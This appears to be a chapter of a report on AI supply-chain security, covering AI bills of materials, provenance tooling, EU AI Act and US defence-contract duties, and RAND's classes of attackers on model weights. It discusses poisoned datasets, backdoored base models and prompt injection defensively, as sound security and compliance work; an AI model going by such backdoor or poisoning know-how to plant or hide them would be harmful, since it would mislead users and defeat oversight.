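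In May 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries proposed minimum elements for AI bills of materials. The guidance (G7, 2026) is voluntary. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), CISA treats the AI elements as a supplement to the general ones for SBOMs, because AI systems are still software. A supplier that wants to follow the advice therefore has two lists to work through. CISA and its partners revised the general list in July, in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*.

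The G7 guidance groups its elements into seven clusters. Allan Friedman, who led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025, liked many of the elements but called many "hard to measure or even hard to define" across organisations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*. But in June 2026 he and Nick Leiserson argued in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* that policymakers should encourage AI vendors to supply AIBOMs. Friedman told CyberScoop that AIBOMs would not solve every AI security problem, and the G7 guidance also describes them as insufficient on their own.

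### CycloneDX and SPDX

Most AIBOMs use CycloneDX or SPDX, which both began as formats for ordinary software. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance and tools, and SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation. In *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild*, Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues (2025) describe how they and other contributors wrote the AI part of SPDX, and consider the two formats comparable in their core capabilities.

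| | CycloneDX | SPDX 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| AI fields since | June 2023 | April 2024 |
| Formal status | Version 1.7 is the Ecma standard ECMA-424 | An earlier version is an ISO standard; version 3 is a draft one |
| How it describes a model | As a component with a model card, a structured description of the model | As an AI package, under an optional "AI profile" |
| How it describes training data | As a separate component that the model card refers to | As a dataset package, under an optional "Dataset profile" |
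| Usual reason to choose it | Managing vulnerabilities, automation | Licence compliance, tracking origins |

The SPDX group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36, but made only a few compulsory because it put adoption ahead of completeness. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package* lists five requirements for a model: the supplier, download location, version, purpose and release time. SPDX's *AI* page adds two licence entries: the licence the publisher declares and the licence the record's author concludes is correct.

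These requirements do not include a hash, a base model or training data. CycloneDX is no stricter in practice. The sample record in CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* covers a text-to-speech model's base model, training data, error rate and ethical risks in some detail, but has no hash or licence. A valid record in either format can therefore lack what a security team needs most during an incident. An organisation should decide for itself which optional fields to make compulsory, a decision that matters more than the choice of format.

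### A record and three searches

The fictional lender wants to sort uploaded documents into payslips, bank statements and everything else. It downloads an open model and fine-tunes it, which means training the model further on the lender's own examples. The table shows a short record for the fine-tuned model, with invented names and shortened hashes.

| Entry | Content | Place in CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
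| Model | document-sorter, version 1.3 | Name and version |
| Owner | Head of analytics | Custom property |
| Base model | formreader 2.0 from Example Labs, hash 4be1…07c9 | Pedigree, under "ancestors" |
| Datasets | lender-documents 2025, internal, hash a830…5d12; open-forms 4, public, copied on 3 March 2026, hash 71fe…c604 | Separate components, linked from the model card |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Licences |
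| Hash of the weights | 9f2c…e41a | Hashes |
| Software | trainkit 4.2, imagetools 1.9 | Separate components |

In April a researcher reports that someone planted false examples in open-forms 4 during the last week of February. The security manager searches the lender's records for the dataset, finds document-sorter and calls the head of analytics. The lender copied the data a week after the attack, so it probably has the false examples. It can confirm this by comparing the hash of its copy with that of a copy known to be poisoned.

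In May, Example Labs discovers a backdoor in formreader 2.0 and publishes the hash of the affected file. A search of the lender's live systems for that hash finds no match, because fine-tuning changed the weights and therefore the hash. The backdoor may have survived the fine-tuning. The base-model entry is the most important one for the lender to include, because it is the only record connecting the two files.

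The third search is harder because it concerns a different public dataset, webscans 7, which the lender never used but Example Labs may have used to train formreader. The dataset has been found to be poisoned. If Example Labs publishes its own AIBOM, the lender can follow the link from its own record and check. Otherwise, the search returns no match, although the correct answer is "unknown". A search tool that reported this as "not affected" would be worse than no tool, because people would stop looking.

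The record also covers only the model. The scoring model's AIBOM would not mention the nightly job unless someone had documented where the records of past loans come from.

### How the study scored public models

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how far such searches could work for public models. They collected 2,942,466 model records from Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, and kept the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads, about 3% of the total. They generated an AIBOM for each one in July 2026 or shortly before, without filling gaps by hand.

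The tool they used reads a model's public page and files and writes a CycloneDX record. According to OWASP's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), its creators launched it at the RSAC security conference in 2025 and later gave it to OWASP. The tool also scores each record out of 100. For each of five categories, it divides the number of fields present by the number of fields in the category and multiplies the result by a weight:

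category score = fields present ÷ total fields × weight

final score = sum of the five category scores × penalty factor

The penalty factor is 1 if few important fields are missing. Two or three missing "critical" fields lower the score by 10%, and four or more lower it by 20%. Five or more missing "important" fields lower it by another 5%.

| Category | Weight | Examples of fields | Average coverage | Points for the lowest record |
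|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | Name and version of the format | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | Purpose, supplier, domain | 40.0% | 8.0 |
| Basic information | 20 | Model name, description, licence | 81.8% | 14.3 |
| Model card | 30 | Datasets, limitations, safety risks | 19.5% | 1.8 |
| External references | 10 | Links to the model's page, code and paper | 68.0% | 5.0 |

The last column shows the calculation for a record with the lowest observed result in every category. For example, it has two of the five metadata fields, which gives 2 ÷ 5 × 20 = 8 points. The five category scores add up to 49.1. The 5% penalty for missing important fields reduces this to 49.1 × 0.95 = 46.6, the lowest score in the study. The average was 54.3 and the highest was 68.7, out of a possible 100.

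### Points for filling in the form

The perfect result for required fields is close to meaningless because the generating tool fills in all four itself. They are the format's name, the format's version, the record's serial number and the record's version number. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* requires the format name to always be "CycloneDX". A model with an empty page would therefore get the full 20 points.

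Many of the other points are nearly as easy to get. At least 99.99% of records have a purpose, a supplier, a name, a type, a version, a package address, a description, a link to the model's page and a download link. These and the required fields are worth about 47 points, or 45 after the 5% penalty. The average model therefore earned only about nine points for information that an undocumented model would lack.

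Almost every record has a description, but Erfan and colleagues found only 211 descriptions that contained more than placeholder text. The presence of a field can therefore mean little, although the counts for other fields are more informative.

| Field | Records that have it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | 71,640 | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 57,496 | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 38,542 | 39.4% |
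| Training settings | 24,884 | 25.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16,393 | 16.7% |
| Link to a research paper | 13,228 | 13.5% |
| Safety risk assessment | 9,555 | 9.8% |
| Meaningful description | 211 | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0 | 0% |

The dataset figure matters most to a security team, because 61% of the models list no datasets. If a popular dataset proves to be poisoned, a search of these records could not rule those models out. Among models with a research paper, 65% list datasets, compared with 35% of those without one. The records for 18,667 models list no licence, datasets or paper.

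The zero for intended use is suspicious, because model cards exist partly to explain what a model is for, and it is hard to believe that none of the publishers of 97,940 models did so. Six other model-card fields are also at zero, including evaluation metrics and ethical considerations. Most likely, the tool fails to extract this information in the form in which publishers write it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction logic may affect which fields appear. The 19.5% for model cards therefore reflects the tool's limits as well as what publishers disclosed. A person reading the pages would probably find more, but nobody has time to read thousands of pages during an incident.

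The score also leaves out some of the most useful information. The study reports no field for a hash of the weights or for the base model, so a publisher could add both without raising the score. Many of the 269 models with the top score are compressed or republished copies of well-known models such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen. A copy can score well on documentation that describes the original, even when someone else has since changed the file.

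These results may not apply to other models. The sample excludes private models and those with few downloads, and 84% of its models generate text. A company can also document its own models much better than strangers document theirs, because it knows which data it used. The study is good evidence that an organisation can't rely on automatically generated records for models it downloads.

### Why a complete record can still be false

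A complete record can still be false, because the OWASP tool copies what publishers wrote and nobody checks it. A publisher who trained on pirated books can list a licensed dataset instead and get the same number of points. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) warn in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* that an attacker can also replace an unsigned record with a false one.

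In *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024), the security firm Trail of Bits said that an AIBOM could not provide a complete security audit, because a static list cannot capture certain aspects of how people train and use a model. The firm also objected that the proposal left out specialised hardware such as graphics processors, which can have flaws of their own. Developers have since proposed several ways to make the records more reliable, mostly by collecting the facts during training.

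### Records made during training

Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026) built AIBoMGen, a training platform that acts as a neutral observer and keeps the records instead of the developer. A developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings but can't run any code on the platform. The platform trains the model in an isolated environment, hashes the input and output files, and puts the hashes in a signed statement. It then writes and signs a CycloneDX record. Anyone with the platform's public key can check whether the record or the files have changed since.

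The extra work took about 0.4 seconds per training run on a computer with a consumer graphics card. That was 2.9% of the total time for a 13-second run and 0.2% for a run of nearly four minutes. The tests varied only the number of passes through the data, which changes training time but not file size. Hashing takes longer for bigger files, so these results don't show how much time the method would add for a large language model.

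Vandendriessche and colleagues report that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to the files it has recorded. However, an intruder who broke out of the isolated environment or stole the signing key could falsify records, and the prototype uses one signing key for everything. It supports only classification and regression tasks in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and allows no custom training code, which rules out much real development work. The platform checks the format of the data but not its quality, so it would train a model on poisoned data in the correct format and sign an accurate record of the training.

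**AIGen** (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) is less strict, and it fits more easily into existing work because it builds on MLflow, a platform many developers already use to track training runs. The tool copies settings and test results from MLflow, collects further details from sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and writes an SPDX 3.0 record. If one source fails, it tries the next. A language model reads code and documentation to fill in descriptive fields, and the model can run on the company's own computers so that private code stays there.

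Pepe and colleagues tested AIGen on eight open-source projects and rated the 124 fields it produced. They judged 59% perfect and 32% good, with only minor details missing. Fields copied from MLflow were consistently perfect. Those written by the language model were worse. It sometimes made up facts or failed to follow long files, and it often lacked the information to describe a model's limitations. The researchers had added MLflow to all eight projects themselves, so a company with patchy tracking should expect worse results.

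The errors in the remaining 9% matter more than their number suggests, because readers would notice a blank field but can't tell an invented limitation from a real one. When required fields are missing, AIGen still issues the record and only logs the gaps, on the assumption that a person will review them. The lender could use AIGen for settings and versions, but should mark every sentence the language model wrote until someone has checked it.

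Hardware-backed proof reduces the need to trust whoever runs the training computer. Some processors have a protected area that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and can sign a statement about what it ran. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe three systems that rely on special hardware. Atlas uses protected Intel processors and logs each step of training and use in a tamper-proof ledger. Laminator produces signed "property cards" about a model's training and behaviour. AICert uses a security chip that measures what software a computer starts with. It also links the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished weights.

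The same review criticises these systems for their cost, their dependence on particular hardware and their lack of standard AIBOM formats. It also notes that researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from protected processors. The review comes from a team with a rival design, AIBoMGen, but the team plans to add protected hardware to it later, partly so that developers could run their own code. For most companies, hardware-backed proof is worth the trouble only when they have a strong reason to distrust whoever trains the model.

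Radanliev and colleagues extend the CycloneDX record to cover a model's results. Their software hashes the model and the tables or predictions it produces, then links the hashes in the record. In a simulated research environment, they reported 98.7% fidelity when reproducing results and a 63% reduction in manual oversight. The test centred on one standard task, predicting cancer outcomes, so it provides little evidence about other uses. Still, a lender could use such a record to establish which version of its scoring model refused an applicant.

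### What a hash or a signature proves

Most organisations will download models long before they have access to any of these systems. Their main protection is comparing the file's hash with the one ETSI requires the developer to publish. Changing one weight produces a different hash, so a match shows that the file is the one the published hash was computed from.

A hash is only as reliable as its source. An intruder who takes over a download page can replace both the file and its hash. A digital signature prevents this as long as the signing key is stored elsewhere. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and users verify the signature with the matching public key, which they must get from a source they trust. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file.

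| What goes wrong | Does a hash on the download page reveal it? | Does the publisher's signature? | Does a signed training record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another site offers an altered copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder replaces both the file and the hash | No | Yes | Yes |
| The publisher lists the wrong dataset | No | No | Yes, if the user has the dataset to compare |
| The correct dataset contains poisoned examples | No | No | No |

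None of these checks proves that a model is harmless. A publisher can sign a model that contains a backdoor, knowingly or because the training data were poisoned, and every copy will pass. Anyone who steals the private key can also sign anything. Publishers can lower that risk by keeping keys in dedicated hardware and replacing them regularly, as Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend for their own platform.

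Hash checks still belong in a baseline because they take almost no effort and stop a real attack. The lender's minimum controls already include them for every system that uses downloaded libraries or models. The lender should get the hash from somewhere other than the download page where possible and verify a signature if the publisher provides one. It can guard against malicious code in the file itself by requiring a format such as Safetensors, which stores weights without executable code. That format doesn't rule out a backdoor in the weights, so the lender still has to test how the model behaves before using it.

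## Mapping legal duties onto controls: the EU AI Act and US defence contracts

A duty-to-control map is a table that links each legal duty to a control, an owner and a piece of evidence. To make one, a company first works out how the law classifies its system and what role the law gives the company. It then breaks each duty into testable statements and finds or adds the control that makes each one true.

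### Class and role under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 applies most of its security duties to "high-risk" systems. Some of these are products, or safety components of products, that need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices. The rest are stand-alone systems for purposes listed in the Act, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties.

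Suppose the fictional lender were based in Dublin. Its scoring model would be high-risk, while its forecasting model and policy search tool would not. The document assistant is harder to classify. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text with the latest changes. Under that text, a system for a listed purpose is exempt from high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. A system can qualify by doing only preparatory work for an assessment, but never if it profiles people. The assistant would probably qualify if it only copied out incomes, but comments in its summaries on whether applicants could afford the loan might count as profiling. To use the exemption, the lender would have to document its reasoning beforehand and register the system.

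"Materially influencing" a decision is a wider test than the US memorandum's "a principal basis", and closer to the one Friedler prefers. However, the exemption for preparatory work reintroduces much of the problem with the US test, because a false income figure from a preparatory tool can still get someone a loan.

Under the Act, a company is a provider if it develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is anyone who uses a system in their work. A company that develops a system and puts it into service for its own use is also a provider, so the lender is both provider and deployer of its scoring model. If it had bought the model, it would be only the deployer, unless it put its own name on the model or substantially modified it.

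These roles only roughly match ETSI's developer and system operator. A contractor that hosts the scoring model for the lender is a system operator under the ETSI standard but is neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act. A company that copies its role from one document to the other could end up with the wrong duties.

### Turning duties into tests

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The control "an employee can retrieve the log entry for any score from the past six months" is testable, unlike "the lender keeps proper logs", because an assessor can pick a refusal from five months ago and ask to see the entry.

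The law sets the six-month retention period, but the lender decides what each log entry contains, such as the time, the applicant's figures, the model version and the score. The map should show which parts are the lender's interpretation, since a regulator may disagree with them.

Writing the statement down also shows that the lender's deletion schedule conflicts with the logging requirement. The lender deletes applicants' documents after 90 days, so a log that relied on them would be incomplete halfway through the required period. The lender can avoid this by logging the figures and a hash of each document. Data protection law can still set a different period for personal data, which then applies instead of the Act's.

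The table applies the method to the scoring model.

| Article | Testable statement | Control and owner | Evidence | Already in place? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | The risk register covers harm to applicants, and a manager has accepted the remaining risk | Yearly risk assessment; system owner | Signed register | In part: the register counts only the lender's losses |
| 10: data | Every training dataset has a recorded source, two approvers and a test for bias | Approval of datasets; head of analytics | Dataset hash with two names, bias results | In part: no test for bias |
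| 11: documentation | The technical file describes the version in use | Update of the file before each release; lead developer | Matching version numbers in the file and the live model | No |
| 12 and 26: logs | An employee can retrieve the entry for any score from the past six months | Logging; head of IT | The entry for a refusal chosen at random | In part: no minimum period |
| 9 and 15: accuracy | The error rate on loans the model has not seen is below a limit set before the test | Tests before each release; lead developer | Dated limit and later results | In part: no limit set in advance |
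| 15: poisoning | The live model comes from approved data and verified libraries | Approval of datasets, verified versions; lead developer | Build record with matching hashes | Yes |
| 15: extraction | The service refuses applications above a broker's limit | Query limits; head of IT | Result of a test that exceeds the limit | Yes |
| 26: oversight | A trained loan officer can overrule any score | Power to overrule; head of lending | Training records, number of scores overruled | No |

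The two rows that the lender already meets in full both concern attacks. Most of the gaps concern applicants, because the Act defines the relevant risks as risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An applicant who is wrongly refused could lose a home, but the refusal would score very low on a scale based on the lender's costs, because the lender loses only a few hundred pounds in interest.

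The ETSI standard lets each operator apply its own risk tolerance, even when other people bear the harm. Article 9 partly fixes this weakness by requiring the provider to consider that harm and to judge the remaining risk acceptable. But the provider still makes that judgement, and for credit scoring it also carries out the conformity assessment, with no outside body involved.

Article 9 is also stricter on testing. ETSI requires tests but sets no pass mark, whereas the Act requires the provider to define its measures and thresholds before testing. The lender could choose a lenient threshold, but it would have to do so before seeing the results.

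The documentation row needs the most new work. The lender must write the technical file before it puts the model into service and keep the file available for ten years. With 120 employees, it would probably count as a small or medium-sized company, so it could use a simplified form that the European Commission has to provide.

Article 26 gives deployers further duties that the table omits for space. They must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk as defined in the Act, they must stop using it and tell the provider and the authorities.

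### What Article 15 requires on cybersecurity

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The system must withstand outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change how it is used, what it produces or how well it performs. Where appropriate, the provider must also take measures against five AI-specific problems:

- poisoned training data
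- poisoned pre-trained components, such as a downloaded base model
- inputs designed to make the model err
- attacks on confidentiality, such as membership inference
- flaws in the model itself

The measures have to cover prevention, detection, response, repair and control of the consequences. A provider that only filters its training data would therefore have a gap if it could not detect poisoning later or retrain the model.

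The list does not name prompt injection, but it fits under inputs designed to make a model err. Article 10 would help more than Article 15 with the lender's nightly job, which copies incomes from the assistant into future training data. Article 10 requires providers to document where data come from, and to check for bias with particular care where a system's outputs influence its later inputs.

"Appropriate" is no easier to assess than ETSI's "proportionate", but only "appropriate" can be enforced by an authority. Breaches of the high-risk duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (or, for a small company, whichever is lower).

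### The new dates

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. The first formal amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026), six days before the duties for stand-alone systems were due to start. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products.

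A stand-alone system already on the market before its compliance date must comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not anyone modifies them.

The lender's scoring model is already in use, so this exemption might cover it, but it is unclear whether routine retraining on new loans would end the exemption. The Act defines a substantial modification partly by whether the provider planned the change in its first conformity assessment, and a model that predates the duties has had no such assessment. To be sure of keeping the exemption, the lender would have to leave the model unchanged even as its borrowers and attackers changed. It would do better to use the extra 16 months to fill the gaps in the table.

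### The missing standard

Orrick reports that problems with technical standards helped cause the delay. The Act leaves the details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains their legal effect, called presumption of conformity. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference has been published in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case.

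ETSI EN 304 223 is a European Standard, but that does not give it a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI, to write the cybersecurity standard for the Act. Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that even a harmonised standard has no special legal status until the Commission cites it in the Official Journal.

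Providers that don't use harmonised standards must document how they meet the Act's requirements, and the lender could cite its ETSI controls in that documentation. It would have to show that each control satisfies the Act, and an authority could reject the argument without first rebutting a presumption of conformity.

CEN and CENELEC are late with the AI standards. A timeline from the Council of the EU shows that their deadline moved from April 2025 to August 2026. Their draft on cybersecurity, prEN 18282, was open for public comment from 15 May to 15 July 2026, according to DIN (2026), the German standards body. In July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed the quality management standard as published and the cybersecurity standard as still under development. After a standard is published, the Commission must still review it before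 the Official Journal can cite it.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC have allowed AI standards to skip the final vote if the first round of national voting is positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. If a standard skips the final vote, its drafters address reviewers' comments only in the next version, so the first version could contain known errors and still acquire legal force. Even so, companies would probably find a flawed standard in early 2027 more useful than a polished one published after the duties have started.

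CEN-CENELEC's draft, *oSIST prEN 18282:2026* (2026), closely follows the wording of Article 15. It sets out measures for each of the five problems, with separate clauses for most of them on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the problem. It also covers threats to generative AI and defines prompt injection, including the indirect kind hidden in a document.

A mandatory annex on AI-specific assets and a clause on acceptance criteria for tests could make it firmer than the ETSI standard. The annex could give an assessor something to compare an inventory with. But a provider may replace any technique that is not "reasonably attainable" with another measure, if it justifies the choice in its documentation. This is sensible for prompt injection, where no complete defence exists, but it also makes it easier for a careless provider to justify weaker measures.

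The draft excludes conventional IT security. A provider that followed it fully could still leave its servers unpatched, so it would also need something like Cyber Essentials. The ETSI standard includes some conventional security measures, such as rules on separate environments.

### One control for several duties

The Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties start in December 2027, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. If a high-risk AI system is also such a product, meeting those requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that the maker's declaration of conformity shows the required level of protection. This would help a company that sells scoring software, but not the lender, which built its model for its own use.

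The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) would matter more to the lender if it held a banking licence. Since January 2025, DORA has required banks and many other financial firms to keep an inventory of their IT assets, record their contracts with technology suppliers and report major incidents. The AI Act also makes allowances for regulated financial institutions. They can keep AI logs and technical files with the records that financial law already requires. Following their existing governance rules also satisfies the duty to have a quality management system, except for the parts on risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting serious incidents. The Act makes no such allowance for Article 15, so a bank has to meet that article's requirements in full.

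The lender could use a single asset inventory for DORA, the technical file and the ETSI standard. It could also use one contract with its language model provider to satisfy DORA and, if the assistant were high-risk, the AI Act's requirement for a written agreement on information and technical access.

The usual mistake is to match duties by their headings. Both laws require incident reports, for example, but they define a reportable incident differently and may require reports to go to different authorities. The lender needs one procedure for noticing incidents and two sets of instructions for reporting them. Where one law sets a stricter version of the same requirement, the testable statement should use that version. A shared control needs closer attention than others because a single failure can put the company in breach of several laws.

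### What Congress ordered for defence contracts

The US has no general equivalent of Article 15, but the government can set security requirements for its suppliers by contract. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains two sections on securing military AI.

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (AGORA, 2025) requires the Defense Department itself to adopt a security policy for all its AI systems. The policy must cover seven named threats, including malicious model files, prompt injection, model extraction and supply-chain attacks, and set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. Its list of threats is more current than the AI Act's, which does not mention prompt injection.

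*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (AGORA, 2025) requires a security framework and then a change to the procurement rules that makes contractors follow it. The framework covers any AI system the department acquires and the components involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, weights, training data, development methods and the software that tests whether the system is trustworthy.

If a company trains a model to recognise vehicles in drone images and sells it to the army, the weights, images and test software are all covered technology. A second company that only stores the images is also subject to the rules, because they apply to storage and hosting as well as development. A chatbot that the first company uses to write its invoices is not covered, because the department has not acquired it.

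The requirements must be proportionate to the harm from theft or tampering and must fit each contractor's work as far as practicable. The strictest rules apply to the most capable systems. The department must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing down AI development.

It is reasonable to count that cost, which a contractor can document with an invoice for an assessment and a schedule showing a three-month delay. But there is no comparable figure for a theft of model weights that did not happen. If officials count measured costs more heavily, they will probably require too little security. They could reduce this bias by estimating losses as ranges, as critics of risk matrices recommend.

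In addition to the framework required by Section 1513, Section 1533 orders one for assessing AI models, which must also include security requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). A contractor may therefore have to map one set of controls onto two frameworks from the same department.

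### Deadlines without visible results

| What the act requires | Deadline | Public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Department-wide AI security policy (1512) | 16 June 2026 | No clear sign of a policy |
| Update to Congress on the contractor framework (1513) | 16 June 2026 | No clear sign of an update |
| Report to Congress on current AI security practice (1512) | 31 August 2026 | No clear sign of a report |
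| The contractor framework itself (1513) | None | No clear sign of a framework |

The department may have sent the update and the report to Congress without publishing them, so their absence from the public record is weak evidence that it missed those deadlines. It is more worrying that the framework has no deadline at all. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that Congress started the department's existing certification scheme for contractors in the defence act for 2020, and that the department finalised it only in autumn 2025.

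That scheme is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Section 1513 requires the department, as far as feasible, to build the AI framework as an extension of its existing frameworks, including CMMC. The second of CMMC's three levels follows NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 requirements for protecting sensitive but unclassified government information. In the first phase, contractors assess themselves. The second phase, due to start on 10 November 2026, would have required many of them to pass an independent assessment.

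The Pentagon suspended phase 2 of its CMMC cybersecurity requirements in July 2026 (Wakeman, 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Government research had suggested that the rule would drive many companies out of defence work, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). Small businesses faced estimated costs of more than $7 billion. A shortage of assessors was another reason for the suspension, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out*.

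Contractors' duties to protect government information did not change. Alspach (2026) reports in *CMMC* that the first phase remains in force, and quotes the head of an IT services firm warning companies not to conclude that "CMMC is dead". According to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026), a task force reviewed the scheme and had outlined several short- and medium-term steps by late October.

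The suspension leaves the department with no general system of independent checks for now. For AI, those checks were the most useful part of the structure that Congress wanted to extend. The department can still add AI requirements to the self-assessments. Even before the suspension, CMMC was poorly suited to AI because it mainly protects the confidentiality of government information. A contractor could meet all 110 requirements and still deliver a model trained on poisoned data.

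### Do binding baselines reward paperwork?

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, criticised CMMC at a conference in September, saying "Compliance doesn't equal security." *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports two further criticisms. An assessment shows how a contractor was doing on one day, while threats keep changing. CMMC also focuses on data and doesn't cover how a manufacturer should protect its production line.

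The department had received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and Davies said that over half supported the pause and some reform. Contractors who find a rule expensive have a good reason to respond, so the figure is better evidence of the rule's cost than of its effectiveness. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) reports that EDUCAUSE, a higher-education technology association, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts.

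The cost argument is strongest for small companies, because much of the price of an assessment doesn't depend on the size of the contract. If an assessment costs $50,000, that is 5% of a $1 million contract but 0.05% of a $100 million one. A rule that drives out the department's small suppliers may not make its other suppliers any safer.

On the other side, Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, wrote that CMMC works and that this was the wrong time to loosen it (Arrington, 2026, *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*). Assessors, who lose business from the pause, asked how the department would now prove that contractors follow the rules. Davies accepted that the department still has to answer that question.

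Two surveys found that contractors' confidence in their compliance was rising while their ability to prove it fell behind (Kovacs, 2026, *Contractors’ CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*). Kiteworks and CyberSheath, which ran the surveys, sell compliance products or services, so they benefit from such findings. Still, the result is plausible, because a company that assesses itself has little reason to look for problems. Neither the surveys nor the responses to the department measure breaches, so they cannot show whether certified contractors are safer.

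The case for a binding baseline is that the buyer bears much of the risk but cannot see into the supplier's systems. If an enemy obtains the weights of the company's drone model, it may learn how to hide vehicles from the model. Soldiers could die as a result, while the company might lose a contract. Without a common minimum, a supplier that spends more on security can also lose the contract to a cheaper one that does not.

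Davies is right that an assessment soon goes out of date, but that is a reason to check more often. The pause leaves the department relying on self-assessments and a few government-led assessments. Self-assessments also go out of date, and the contractors who complete them want good results. The pause therefore saves contractors money but does not do much about the problem Davies described.

The evidence a baseline accepts largely determines how much it rewards paperwork. In the lender's table, a signed risk register can look perfect even if nobody thought about the risks. Asking an employee to retrieve a log entry, or sending the service an application above the limit to see whether it refuses, tests whether the control works. Such tests are also easy enough to repeat every month, and software can run many of them.

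The department could build its AI framework around a short list of such checks for every contractor, and pay for independent assessments only where theft or tampering would do the most damage. Section 1513 allows this because it provides for requirements that fit both the risk and the contractor's work. Small suppliers would pay less, and the department would have better evidence than a form filled in by the supplier.

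## Protecting model weights: baselines graded by attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) sorts attackers into five classes and sets out the protection a developer would need against each one. NIST's baselines are based instead on how much harm a failure would do.

The report covers only the theft of weights from frontier models, the most capable of their time. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but someone with a copy of the weights could run it for an estimated half a cent or less per 750 words. A thief would also escape the developer's monitoring and restrictions.

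### Five classes of attacker

| Class | Operations it covers |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Attempts by amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2 | Moderate or opportunistic efforts by professional hackers |
| OC3 | Attacks by major criminal groups, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which the most capable states can run more than 100 times a year |
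| OC5 | The handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority |

OC stands for operational capacity. The classes describe operations rather than people, so the same intelligence agency can run mostly OC4 operations but an OC5 operation when a target matters enough. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3 should probably stop attackers up to OC3. For SL5, RAND requires only that someone could "plausibly" claim the system stops most top-priority operations.

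To decide which controls belong at which level, the researchers first listed routes an attacker could take to a model's weights. They interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. The researchers included a route if they found evidence that someone had used it, if most experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts knew of secret cases. The list has 38 routes in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins.

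The experts then rated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5. They assumed the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection. A control against a route goes into the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that route. Eight routes score 1 for the first three classes, so defences against those routes first become necessary at SL4 or SL5.

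The ratings describe a single operation, so the chance of theft over repeated attempts can be much higher. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64).

### What SL3 and SL4 add

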